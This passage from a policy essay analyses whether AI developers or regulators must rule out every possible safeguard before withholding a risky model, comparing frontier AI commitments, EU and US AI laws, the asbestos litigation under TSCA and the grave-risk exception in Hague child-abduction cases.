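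"Cannot" might mean that no mitigation would keep the risk down. The developer would then have to find the risk unmitigable before the promise took effect, and any untried idea could delay that finding, as it could under a literal reading of Microsoft's pledge to pause. The word might also mean that the developer has no adequate mitigation in place when it has to decide, in which case an unmitigated risk would be enough to trigger the promise. Press reports at the time did not settle the question. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) described a promise to end the development of systems that are "beyond saving", which implies that nothing would help. ITPro wrote that the companies would stop further development if a model breached the limits, and then quoted the commitment's condition about mitigations.

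The rest of the document mostly supports reading "cannot" as "none in place". In the sentence before the one quoted, signatories agree to set out how they will develop and deploy a model that has reached a threshold "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". A developer that cannot make that assessment has to stop, whether or not a better filter might exist. The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" has the same effect, because the risk counts as intolerable until someone has dealt with it.

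The sentence containing "cannot" therefore has a narrower role. The words "in the extreme" and "at all" suggest that it covers abandoning a model, while the sentence before it covers holding one back while work continues. It makes sense to ask whether any available mitigation would be enough before abandoning a model for good. Signatories also agree to identify additional mitigations as needed, but the document does not require them to do so before stopping.

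The commitments are vaguer about proof, because they leave the assessment to the developer and set no standard for it. In the earlier example of the biology model, a developer that saw a 60 percent chance that its safeguards were sufficient could report that it had assessed the risk of general release as below its threshold. A more cautious developer with the same evidence could decline to make that assessment, and both would have kept the commitments.

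### How the EU's code handles an unacceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company that thinks its model is an exception has to convince the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

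Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code as a voluntary tool, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

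The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, applies only to models with systemic risk. Commitment 4 of that chapter requires a company to first write down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the gravest risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the current model has not reached. It must also justify its claim that these criteria keep the risk acceptable.

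The company then applies the criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the chance that the model will gain abilities after testing, that the tests missed abilities it already has, and that users will get around the safeguards. The code does not give a formula, but in the notation used earlier, if *r̂*(*s*) is the estimated residual risk and *m* is the margin, the company may proceed only if *r̂*(*s*) + *m* ≤ *a*. The margin therefore works much like a stricter standard of proof for the developer. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 10 on some scale, the estimate is 8, and the tests are poor enough to require a margin of 3. The total is 11, so the company withholds the model even though its best estimate is under the limit. Better tests might justify a margin of 1, and the company could then release the model without any new safeguard.

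Under Commitment 4, a company that has not determined that the risks are acceptable must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary" before proceeding. It must also implement mitigations and then repeat the whole assessment.

The code does not require a company to try mitigations before withholding a model. Withholding comes first in the list and is not conditional on mitigations having failed. It is triggered when the company has not found the risks acceptable, which is an unmitigated risk in the sense defined earlier. The phrase "as necessary" could be read as putting mitigation first. A company with a model already on the market might argue that a recall is unnecessary because a better filter will be ready next week. That argument fails for an unreleased model, because the code lets a company proceed only after it has found the risks acceptable. For a released model,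 the code is less clear about whether access may continue while the company looks for a fix.

Companies still write and apply their own criteria, but before release a signatory must send a report justifying its decision to proceed to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory must also explain the safety margin in the report and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company in the example developer's position would have to include its doubts about the partial answer, or leave them out and risk a regulator finding them later.

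### What the AI Act adds

Article 9(5) of the AI Act does impose a duty to search for mitigations, but for a different class of product: high-risk AI systems, which include tools for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. Once the rules for these systems apply, providers will have to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and add controls, where appropriate, for the risks they cannot eliminate. The residual risk must also be acceptable.

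Before selling a recruitment tool, a company would therefore have to consider whether a better design could lower the risk further, even if the present risk was already acceptable. If it decides not to sell the tool, Article 9(5) does not require it to explain which designs it tried. The "technically feasible" standard is demanding because it does not mention cost. However, the Act also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which limits how far beyond current practice they have to look.

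The example's biology model would fall under Article 9(5) only if someone built it into a high-risk system. The Commission's main power over the model comes from Article 93, which it has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. It can request mitigations if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article lists mitigation before withdrawal but does not require the Commission to try mitigation first.

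Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer mitigations. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make the offer binding and close the case. This resembles the burden-shifting rule described earlier, because the company answers the Commission's concern with safeguards and the Commission then has to decide whether they are good enough. The model can stay on the market in the meantime.

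EU law also has a general principle of proportionality, which requires an authority choosing between suitable measures to take the least onerous one. If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of the example model, the developer could argue in court that linking accounts by payment details would have closed the gap. The Commission would probably need a good answer, but a court seems unlikely to require it to rule out safeguards that neither side had raised. Of the existing rules on AI, this principle comes closest to a duty to search for mitigations before refusing deployment, but it applies to the regulator, and a developer that withholds its own model has no such duty.

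### California's law and New York's abandoned ban

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, and reviews whether those mitigations are adequate when it decides whether to deploy. The law does not forbid any release or set a maximum acceptable level of risk. A developer could therefore meet the framework requirement while accepting a good deal of risk, provided that it described its approach and then followed it.

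When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the developer's failure to comply with its own framework counts as a violation.

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended text, which New York finished adopting in March 2026, drops the ban and closely follows California's law. From January 2027, large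 developers will have to publish frameworks, comply with them and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The abandoned ban would have made mitigations matter in court for a different reason than the frameworks do. American courts often judge whether a risk is unreasonable by asking what further precautions were available and what they would have cost. A developer that had ignored a cheap and effective filter would therefore have had a weaker defence than one that had tried every sensible precaution. This would have encouraged developers to look for mitigations before releasing a model, but it would not have required them to look before withholding one, since a company that deploys nothing cannot break a ban on deployment.

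The attorney general would have had to prove the state's case, but doubt about the safeguards would not necessarily have helped the developer. The ban concerned an unreasonable *risk* of harm, so the state would not have had to prove that the safeguards would fail. In the biology example, a 40 percent chance that the safeguards are inadequate might itself be an unreasonable risk, because hundreds of people could die.

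### When a company's own wording becomes a legal duty

Ambiguous wording in a company's framework used to be mainly a problem for its own staff, but under these laws it can affect whether the company owes a penalty. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and its framework calls for safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it did not believe this model could. It maintained that it had complied with the law.

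The phrase "sufficiently minimize" in OpenAI's framework could cause a similar dispute. A judge might decide that it refers to a conclusion reached by OpenAI's own reviewers, in which case the attorney general would have to show that they never reached that conclusion or ignored the required procedure. Or the judge might decide that the safeguards must actually be sufficient. The attorney general would then have to prove that they were not, and would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced, even though the company's own process does not allow release when there is that much doubt.

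A framework that promises a pause only when the company "cannot" mitigate a risk is even harder to enforce. If a court reads that word literally, the attorney general has to prove that no available safeguard would have worked, and the company could answer with any plausible idea it had not yet tested. The company's wording would then require the state to rule out every mitigation. A promise not to release "until" the company has validated its safeguards is much easier to enforce, because the attorney general can ask to see the validation.

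A company that can be fined for breaking its own policy has a reason to promise less in it. It can also write a separate document for the regulator, as Anthropic did when it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that the company was willing to make one submission for the law and keep another "for real". Companies have good reasons to separate their legal duties from their wider ambitions, but the public then cannot assume that the stricter document is the enforceable one.

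SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to weaken its framework quietly. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. These provisions do not stop a developer from weakening its framework if it discloses the change.

### Who would have to prove what under Amodei's proposals

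Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that governments need to be able to stop a release themselves. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough, though they had felt like all that was possible (Amodei, 2026). The legislative framework Anthropic published with the essay would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026).

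The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared Anthropic's plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. Under the plan, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, did not allow the evaluator to block a deployment.

Amodei's language in June put the burden of persuasion on the developer. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that releases should be blocked or reversed if models "do not meet high standards of safety". As long as biologists disagree about the partial answer, the biology model has not met a high standard for general release, so the regulator could block it without settling that disagreement.

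In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Two of them, including one on mandatory testing, would let the government stop a model. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block commercial releases, as well as internal training and deployment, "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public". He wanted a well-defined administrative process so that these decisions would not be arbitrary or secret.

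This wording leans towards putting the burden on the regulator to find that the model presents an unacceptable risk. As with New York's abandoned ban, serious doubt about the safeguards could be part of that risk. But a developer could reply that an inconclusive test shows only that the size of the risk is unknown. A statute would need to specify whether that reply is sufficient.

Amodei's principle on pacing AI progress is closer to the presumptive rule. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The regulator would show that the model had crossed the threshold, and the developer would presumably have to show that its safeguards were equivalent. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observed that the two principles together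 come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even when no harm was imminent.

Whether the law in effect requires a licence could decide who carries the burden of proof. In formal hearings before American agencies, the party proposing an order must prove its case unless a statute provides otherwise. An agency that wants to block a model would therefore carry the burden, but a developer that needs approval before it can proceed would carry it instead, and would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. Two bills with the same safety tests could lead to opposite results on general release of the biology model if one gave the agency power to block the release and the other required the agency's approval.

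Other American proposals put more of the burden on the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Imminence would be hard to establish for a model that gives a novice partial help with a weapon nobody has yet tried to build. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, describes another route, in which a licensed private verifier finds a product too dangerous and an attorney general asks a court to block it. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a blueprint from an advocacy group, would also have the government go to court, where the party suing normally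 has to prove its case.

On the day Amodei's November essay appeared, Parekh recounts, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI capability that developers would raise only as safeguards are proven. They did not give the government a role in applying those limits. A burden of proof has little force if the developer who carries it also decides whether it has been met. thezvi raised a related doubt that the mandatory tests and audits in Amodei's plan may lack enforcement, and wrote that Anthropic should explain how to provide it.

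Neither of Amodei's blocking powers, as described, would require the regulator to show that no mitigation could work. Courts might still require it to consider some alternatives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court faulted a federal agency for dropping a car-safety requirement without considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The court also said that an agency need not consider every conceivable alternative. Under a similar standard, a regulator that blocked the biology model would have to explain why access for vetted institutions was not enough, if the developer had proposed it, but could leave testing the untried filters to the developer.

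## The case for considering every mitigation before refusing release

No framework or law described so far contains the exhaustion rule, and nobody prominent in the AI debate appears to defend it in full. The case for it is still serious, because refusing to release a useful model can also do harm. For forty years, American law on toxic chemicals held a regulator to a duty close to the exhaustion rule, and the results are the best evidence of what such a duty does.

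### What a refusal costs

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could probably also help a laboratory design a vaccine. If the developer in the earlier example withholds its biology model from everyone, some of that work will take longer, and people may fall ill in the meantime. Similarly, a model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for the people who repair the software. Nobody can name the patients who would have been vaccinated sooner, so reviewers can easily overlook them.

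Refusing release is also the most drastic measure, since it gives up all of a model's benefits. Restricting who may use the model, or for what, might keep most of the benefits and remove most of the danger. A reviewer who compares only the proposed release with no release won't find out whether such a restriction would work.

Reviewers also have personal reasons to refuse. If they approve a model and it causes a disaster, people will know who approved it, but hardly anyone will trace a delayed vaccine back to a refusal. Refusing can then become a habit. Reviewers will find it harder to refuse out of caution alone if they have to write down which alternatives they considered and why each one fell short.

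The rule would also make it harder for developers to excuse their neglect of safeguards. A company that has spent little on safeguards may find it convenient to call a risk unmitigable, because the word implies that more spending would have been pointless. It might say this while still using the model internally, or while arguing that it may as well publish the weights because no safeguard would survive publication. Under the rule, the company would have to show what it had built and tested before making the claim. This is a good reason to make developers search for safeguards, but not to release a model when the search is incomplete, because the company would then benefit from its neglect.

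The nearest views in the AI debate come from people who are wary of restricting open weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked critics to show what risks open models add beyond those of existing tools, and to consider how easily society could defend against them. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models without restricting them for now. Both positions require evidence from whoever wants a restriction, but neither would require that person to rule out every safeguard.

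### Ten years of work on asbestos

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control dangerous chemicals. If the EPA found that a chemical presented an unreasonable risk, section 6 required it to protect the public adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". The Act listed the measures the EPA could use, which ranged from warning labels to limits on quantity to a total ban.

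In 1979 EPA began work on asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes lung cancer. A panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies and held public meetings. In 1986 EPA concluded that the risk was unreasonable and proposed several options, including three kinds of phased ban and a labelling scheme. It then updated its data, took more comments and let companies cross-examine most of its witnesses. The final rule, issued in 1989, banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. EPA expected it to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

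Asbestos companies challenged the rule in a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, and won most of the case, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Judge Jerry Smith presumed that the rule was valid, so the companies had to find a flaw in it. But EPA still had to justify its claim that the banned products presented an unreasonable risk "no matter how regulated". In the notation used earlier, EPA claimed that *r*(*s*) > *a* for every *s* in *S*, where *S* contains regulations instead of safeguards. Smith added that EPA carried a heavier burden for a ban than for a milder rule.

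EPA had not tried to meet that burden. It compared a world with no further regulation under the Act with a world in which nobody made asbestos. It declined to estimate how many lives a milder rule would save, or to compare the ban with workplaces that used existing control technology. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates.

EPA reasoned that no level of exposure to asbestos was free of risk. Smith replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. He said EPA should have decided what risk was acceptable, then calculated the costs and benefits of each measure, starting with the least burdensome. A ban could not stand if any milder regulation would have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

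The ruling on brakes shows how a measure that may well have been justified can fail for lack of a documented search for alternatives. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths EPA hoped to prevent, and Smith thought EPA's work on them was the most impressive in the record. The companies argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure by as much as 90 percent. Smith would have been tempted to side with EPA on that dispute, and he accepted that EPA might be right that only a ban would do. He still rejected the ban because EPA had not worked through the alternatives or studied the dangers of substitute brakes.

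### The risks of the substitutes

Smith's concern about substitutes supports the first argument for exhausting every mitigation, that refusing release can harm people. A study EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers found that substitute brakes might not be safe. The problem was worst for older cars, which had brakes designed for asbestos. EPA had not checked whether extra road deaths would outnumber the lives it expected to save.

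For water pipes, EPA expected the ban to save about three lives over thirteen years, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million per life saved. The most likely substitute was PVC, whose manufacture involves a known carcinogen. In separate proceedings, EPA had estimated that PVC plants might cause as many as twenty deaths a year. The comparison is loose because that figure covered the plants as a whole rather than just the extra pipe a ban would require, but EPA had not made a better one.

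Even so, the Fifth Circuit did not require a complete search. Smith wrote that EPA had no duty to "seek out and test every workplace substitute". The agency had to examine a substitute's dangers only after someone presented credible evidence of them. Its duty to consider milder regulations was stricter, but covered only the kinds of measures Congress had listed. That still left much to examine, since a limit on quantity can be set at any figure.

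The rule had other faults. EPA had estimated exposure with a method it disclosed only after the hearings had closed, and Smith found some of the costs absurdly high for the lives saved. We therefore cannot tell from the case whether the ban would have survived if EPA had considered every milder measure and changed nothing else.

### What followed the decision

The court left EPA free to ban products that companies no longer made, a point it had to clarify a month later (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). It sent the rest of the rule back for EPA to reconsider. EPA could have filled the gaps and tried again, but according to Rothschild (2024), it never again used this power to seek a ban on a chemical, and the Act came to be seen as a dead letter.

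GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that EPA had issued rules on only five existing chemicals between 1976 and 2009, and it wanted lawmakers to reduce the evidence EPA needed. The search duty cannot be the only reason for so few rules. EPA was already slow in the Act's first fifteen years, when it issued at most five, and it believed it had to do extensive cost-benefit analysis before it could restrict a chemical. But the asbestos decision seems to have made EPA give up on bans.

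In 2016, Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to leave costs out of its initial finding on risk (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, 2025). EPA finished evaluating chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still in commercial use in the United States, in December 2020 and banned six uses of it in March 2024. Campaigners quoted in Rodgers's *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge* (2026) complain that some producers have up to 12 years to comply.

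The second ban followed the removal of the search duty, but it was a much smaller undertaking than the first, because most asbestos products had already disappeared from the market, and it still took nearly eight years from the amendment. The timing therefore doesn't establish that the duty blocked a ban for 25 years or that removing it produced one.

The argument over alternatives continued in the challenge to the 2024 rule, where the American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry association, maintained that EPA had considered no real alternative to a ban. In June 2025, EPA asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the rule, but it withdrew the request three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

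On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenges to EPA's asbestos rule because neither the companies nor the unions and health groups on the other side had shown that the rule injured them. The ban remains in force. The judges did not decide whether EPA had exceeded its powers, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*.

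Another panel of the same court had already shown that a duty to search for alternatives can remain after the wording that created it is gone. In September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the panel struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. According to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*, EPA had examined 53 uses and was phasing out all but 13, on the assumption that companies could not meet a stricter exposure limit. The judges found too little evidence for that assumption. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* reports that they also found EPA had not sufficiently considered alternatives to a ban.

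The judges relied on a phrase that Congress had left in the Act, which allows EPA to regulate "to the extent necessary", and did not restore the "least burdensome" test. They acknowledged that they did not need to decide this point, so later courts may give it less weight. Even so, anyone drafting a law that lets a regulator restrict AI models "as necessary" should expect companies to argue that a restriction was unnecessary because a milder one might have worked. Legislators who don't want to create a duty to search for milder options should say so in the text.

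In the methylene chloride case, EPA was unsure that a safeguard would work and treated that doubt as a reason for prohibition, but the judges wanted evidence that the safeguard would fail. EPA's position resembles the presumptive frameworks described earlier. Under OpenAI's framework, such doubt would be enough to hold back a model at the High threshold.

### How far the asbestos lesson carries over

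The asbestos case is strong evidence against requiring a regulator to rule out every milder measure while a dangerous product stays on sale. The companies had no reason to hurry, because they could keep selling while EPA studied each option. They also knew more than EPA about what controls would cost and how well they would work. An AI developer defending a model already in public use would have the same advantages. A regulator that took ten years, or even two, to finish its analysis would probably be ruling on a model the company had long since replaced.

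The lesson applies less strongly to a developer that withholds its own model. The Act restricted what the government could impose on unwilling firms, so a manufacturer that wanted to stop making asbestos brakes in 1985 did not need EPA's permission or a study of alternatives. Likewise, a developer that decides against a release is not forcing that decision on an unwilling firm and does not need a court to approve it.

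EPA's defeat is also weaker evidence against a modest duty to search for mitigations than against an exhaustive one. In ten years of work, EPA produced a large record on the dangers of asbestos and several timetables for a ban, but hardly any estimates of what a milder rule would achieve. Estimating the effects of labels, quantity limits and workplace controls would have taken a small part of that effort and might have satisfied the court on this point. A reviewer of an AI model could make the same mistake by running hundreds of tests of the model's capabilities but never testing a second set of safeguards.

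### Whom the rule would bind in AI

If the rule bound developers, they would have to search for every mitigation before deciding not to release their own products. Companies often drop products because they are unprofitable, and an AI developer could avoid the rule by claiming the same about its model. Closing this loophole would mean forcing developers to justify every unreleased model, or even to release some against their will. A milder duty makes more sense, such as requiring a developer that publicly calls a risk unmitigable to publish what it tried, while leaving it free to withhold the model no matter what it tried.

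The rule would do more damage if it bound a company's internal safety reviewers. They depend for engineers and computing time on other staff, who often want the model released. Whenever the reviewers were ready to refuse, the product team could suggest another filter, and the reviewers would have to consider it first. They might never finish, because the possible combinations of safeguards multiply far faster than the safeguards themselves. All that time, they would be right that present safeguards fall short but unable to act on it. It would be better to let them refuse on that finding and leave the product team to look for something that works.

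The case for requiring a search for mitigations is strongest when a regulator overrules a developer. The regulator is imposing a loss on someone else, may know less about the model, and could use its power carelessly or for political ends. Courts already expect agencies to give alternatives some consideration, as the airbag case showed. A rule requiring the regulator to rule out every mitigation would go much further. The developer could defeat an order by naming one safeguard the regulator had not examined, even if the developer had never built it.

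### The exhaustion rule and the biology model

In the running example, a regulator bound by the exhaustion rule could not refuse general release just because testers had found a gap in the safeguards. It would first have to consider account checks, then stricter filters, then every combination of the two, and so on. Every filter can be set at many levels of strictness, so the developer could always suggest another setting to consider.

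If the model stays unreleased during the search, the result for general release is the same as under the presumptive rule, but with much more testing. If the developer may release the model unless the regulator finishes the search, which is the arrangement the asbestos companies had, the public gets a model with a known gap in its safeguards.

An open-weight release should be easier to refuse, because one argument rules out every safeguard that runs on the developer's servers. But the exhaustion rule would still require the regulator to consider a new model trained without the dangerous biology. Read literally, the rule would let the developer insist that the regulator wait until someone had trained and tested that model. This might take months and would provide little evidence about whether the existing weights are safe to publish.

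In the example, the rule helps most if the reviewer's first instinct is to withhold the model from everyone. Having to consider intermediate options would lead the reviewer to vetted access, which would let vaccine laboratories use the model while the developer watched for split questions. EPA missed its intermediate options because it compared only the two extremes. Here the developer has already proposed vetted access, so the reviewer could find it by reading the application.

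## The case for a limited search: the grave-risk exception in child-abduction law

A reviewer might have to consider only the safeguards that someone has proposed, plus any that are obvious. Since 2022, American judges have had a limited duty of this kind when deciding whether to send home a child whom one parent has taken abroad. For more than twenty years before that, federal courts in and around New York followed a rule much closer to requiring judges to consider every possible safeguard, so child-abduction law offers a rare chance to compare the two approaches.

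### Return is the rule and danger the exception

The 1980 Hague Convention covers parents who take a child to another country, or keep the child there, in breach of the other parent's custody rights. It had 101 member countries by 2022, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Golan v. Saada*. Its premise is that courts in the country where the child normally lives should decide custody. A judge in the other country therefore ordinarily orders the child's return and leaves custody to those courts. Judges must use their fastest procedures, and if they haven't decided within six weeks, the parent seeking return can ask for an explanation of the delay.

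Under the grave-risk exception in Article 13(b) of the Convention, a judge "is not bound to order the return of the child" if the parent who opposes it establishes a grave risk that return would cause the child physical or psychological harm or otherwise put the child in an intolerable situation. The Convention doesn't mention ameliorative measures, which are conditions that might make a return safe, such as a court order keeping a violent parent away.

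The statute that applies the Convention in the United States divides the burden of proof between the parents. The parent who wants the child back must show that the other parent probably broke the custody rules. American law then strongly presumes that the child should be returned, and the other parent must prove any grave risk by clear and convincing evidence, which is a heavy burden.

### The full range of options in *Blondin v. Dubois*

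The near-exhaustive rule came from a case about two French children. Their father had repeatedly beaten their mother, often in front of them, and had once twisted an electrical cord around his daughter's neck and threatened to kill her. In 1997 the mother took the children to New York without his consent. The trial judge, Chin, refused in 1998 to send them back, as he recounts in *Blondin v. Dubois*. He had considered two alternatives, but he rejected a temporary stay with the girl's godmother, and the father said he had no money left to house the family elsewhere.

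In August 1999 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set this refusal aside. It accepted that the father was dangerous but wanted a fuller analysis of the arrangements that might let the children go home safely. Chin wrote to the French justice ministry and the US State Department, heard from a French family lawyer and a child psychiatrist, and interviewed the children in his chambers. He learned that the mother could ask a French court for temporary custody and would get free legal help and social services. The father promised to pay for flights and three weeks in a hotel, and French prosecutors agreed not to charge the mother over the abduction.

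These offers did not address the danger the psychiatrist had found. He concluded that the children were recovering from trauma and would almost certainly relapse in France, even if they lived apart from their father, because the abuse had happened there. The father offered no evidence against this. Chin found that any arrangement would fail, and Cabranes (2001) upheld the refusal on the second appeal in *Blondin v. Dubois*. He wrote that the French authorities were willing to help but could not ensure that a return would not bring the disorder back.

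Chin found the risk unmitigable without trying every arrangement. He had good evidence that the children would be in danger in France even if their father stayed away, and this ruled out every arrangement because all of them involved living there. Similarly, publishing a model's weights defeats every safeguard that runs on the developer's servers. The extra search took about five months and didn't change the outcome, but it put the refusal on firmer ground, because in 1998 nobody had established that the danger would remain without the father.

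In a footnote to its 2001 *Blondin* decision, the Second Circuit told judges that they could not refuse to return a child until they had considered the "full range of options" for making the return safe, even if the parent seeking it had proposed none. Other appeals courts disagreed about whether judges must always consider ameliorative measures. A federal judge in Alabama found the range of efforts that *Blondin* required "more than a little disquieting" (Garbolino, *Case Commentary*, 2022).

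### *Golan v. Saada*

Narkis Golan, an American, married Isacco Saada, an Italian, and their son was born in Milan in 2016. Saada pushed and slapped her, pulled her hair and once told her family that he would kill her. The boy saw much of the abuse. In July 2018 Golan took him to the United States for a wedding, then moved into a domestic violence shelter instead of returning to Italy. Saada petitioned for the boy's return that September.

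After a nine-day trial, the judge found that return would expose the boy to a grave risk. Saada had not targeted him, but undisputed expert evidence showed that domestic violence harms the development of a child who lives with it. Saada's own expert said Saada could not control his anger. The judge still ordered the boy's return, because *Blondin* required her to look for measures that would make it safe, and Saada had offered to pay Golan $30,000, stay away from her and begin therapy.

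The Second Circuit rejected this plan in 2019 because it depended largely on promises that no court could enforce, and the judge's own findings gave ample reason to doubt that Saada would keep them. But the appeals court did not then refuse the return. The record left open whether sufficient measures existed, so the judge had to keep looking. In the terms used earlier, the risk was still unmitigated, and she had to determine whether it was unmitigable.

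Over nine months, the judge held conferences, ordered more briefs, and corresponded with the State Department and the Italian justice ministry. At her instruction, the parents applied to the Italian courts. A court there barred Saada from approaching Golan for a year, ordered supervision of his visits with the boy, and told social services to oversee his therapy and parenting classes. The judge also required Saada to pay Golan $150,000. She then ordered the boy's return again, and the Second Circuit affirmed.

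The long search did improve the protection. An Italian court order replaced a private promise, and the payment grew fivefold. The US Supreme Court nonetheless unanimously rejected the *Blondin* rule in June 2022. Justice Sonia Sotomayor began with the wording of Article 13(b). Once a judge finds a grave risk, the duty to return the child falls away, and the judge may order return or refuse it. The Convention neither requires nor forbids considering ameliorative measures first.

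Saada mainly argued that a judge can't tell whether a risk is grave without knowing what could reduce it. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the two questions often overlap and that judges may sensibly consider them together. But the questions are still separate, and a judge deciding whether a risk is grave need not investigate every measure that might reduce it. Sotomayor also objected to the Second Circuit's instruction to return children "if at all possible" because it put return above the child's safety, which the Convention also protects.

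### When a judge must look and when a judge may stop

The U.S. Supreme Court requires judges to respond to serious arguments that the parties raise in time. Judges should also ordinarily address any ameliorative measure that the parties propose or that the circumstances "obviously" suggest. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of an epidemic in one part of a country, which would naturally lead a judge to ask whether the child could go to another part. Judges have no duty to look for measures beyond these.

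Even when somebody has proposed a measure, a judge may decline to consider it for any of several reasons:

- it would not work, because the danger is too serious or because the judge reasonably expects a parent to disobey it;
- it would draw the judge into deciding custody, which belongs to the courts at home;
- it would prolong the case too much.

The child's physical and psychological safety takes priority throughout. If the danger is serious enough, as with sexual abuse, a judge may refuse return without discussing conditions. Any measures a judge imposes should be temporary and limited to what a safe return needs. Sotomayor thought the *Blondin* rule was hard to reconcile with the Convention's demand for speed, and noted that applying it had taken nine months in this case. Appeals courts review these choices only for abuse of discretion, so a judge who stops looking for measures at a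 reasonable point should be safe from reversal.

How widely judges must search now depends largely on what counts as an obvious measure, and the epidemic is the opinion's only example. A narrow reading would limit judges to what the parents propose, while a broad one could bring back much of the *Blondin* search, since a lawyer can make almost any measure look obvious in hindsight.

### The boy's case after the ruling

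The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether the Italian measures were good enough. Although the judge was free to refuse the boy's return without searching for protective measures, in August 2022 she ordered it for the third time. Golan appealed but died suddenly in October, before the appeals court had ruled.

Her death undid the protection plan, which had assumed the boy would travel with her and live in her care. A Milan court revoked its protective order in January 2023 and left a juvenile court to decide custody. Donnelly, the trial judge, refused the return in her fourth ruling on the petition, *Saada v. Golan* (2024). A psychologist had examined the boy, by then seven years old, over seven months and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. The parties' Italian lawyers disagreed about whether he would have to live in an institution while the juvenile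 court decided. An Italian judge whom Donnelly consulted through an official network thought this would be a last resort. Donnelly held that even a remote possibility of placement in an institution was too great a risk for this child.

Saada objected that the psychologist had not said the boy *would* suffer harm. Donnelly replied that the law required her to find a risk of harm, considering both how likely the harm was and how bad it would be. She could therefore find that the risk existed without being certain the boy would be harmed.

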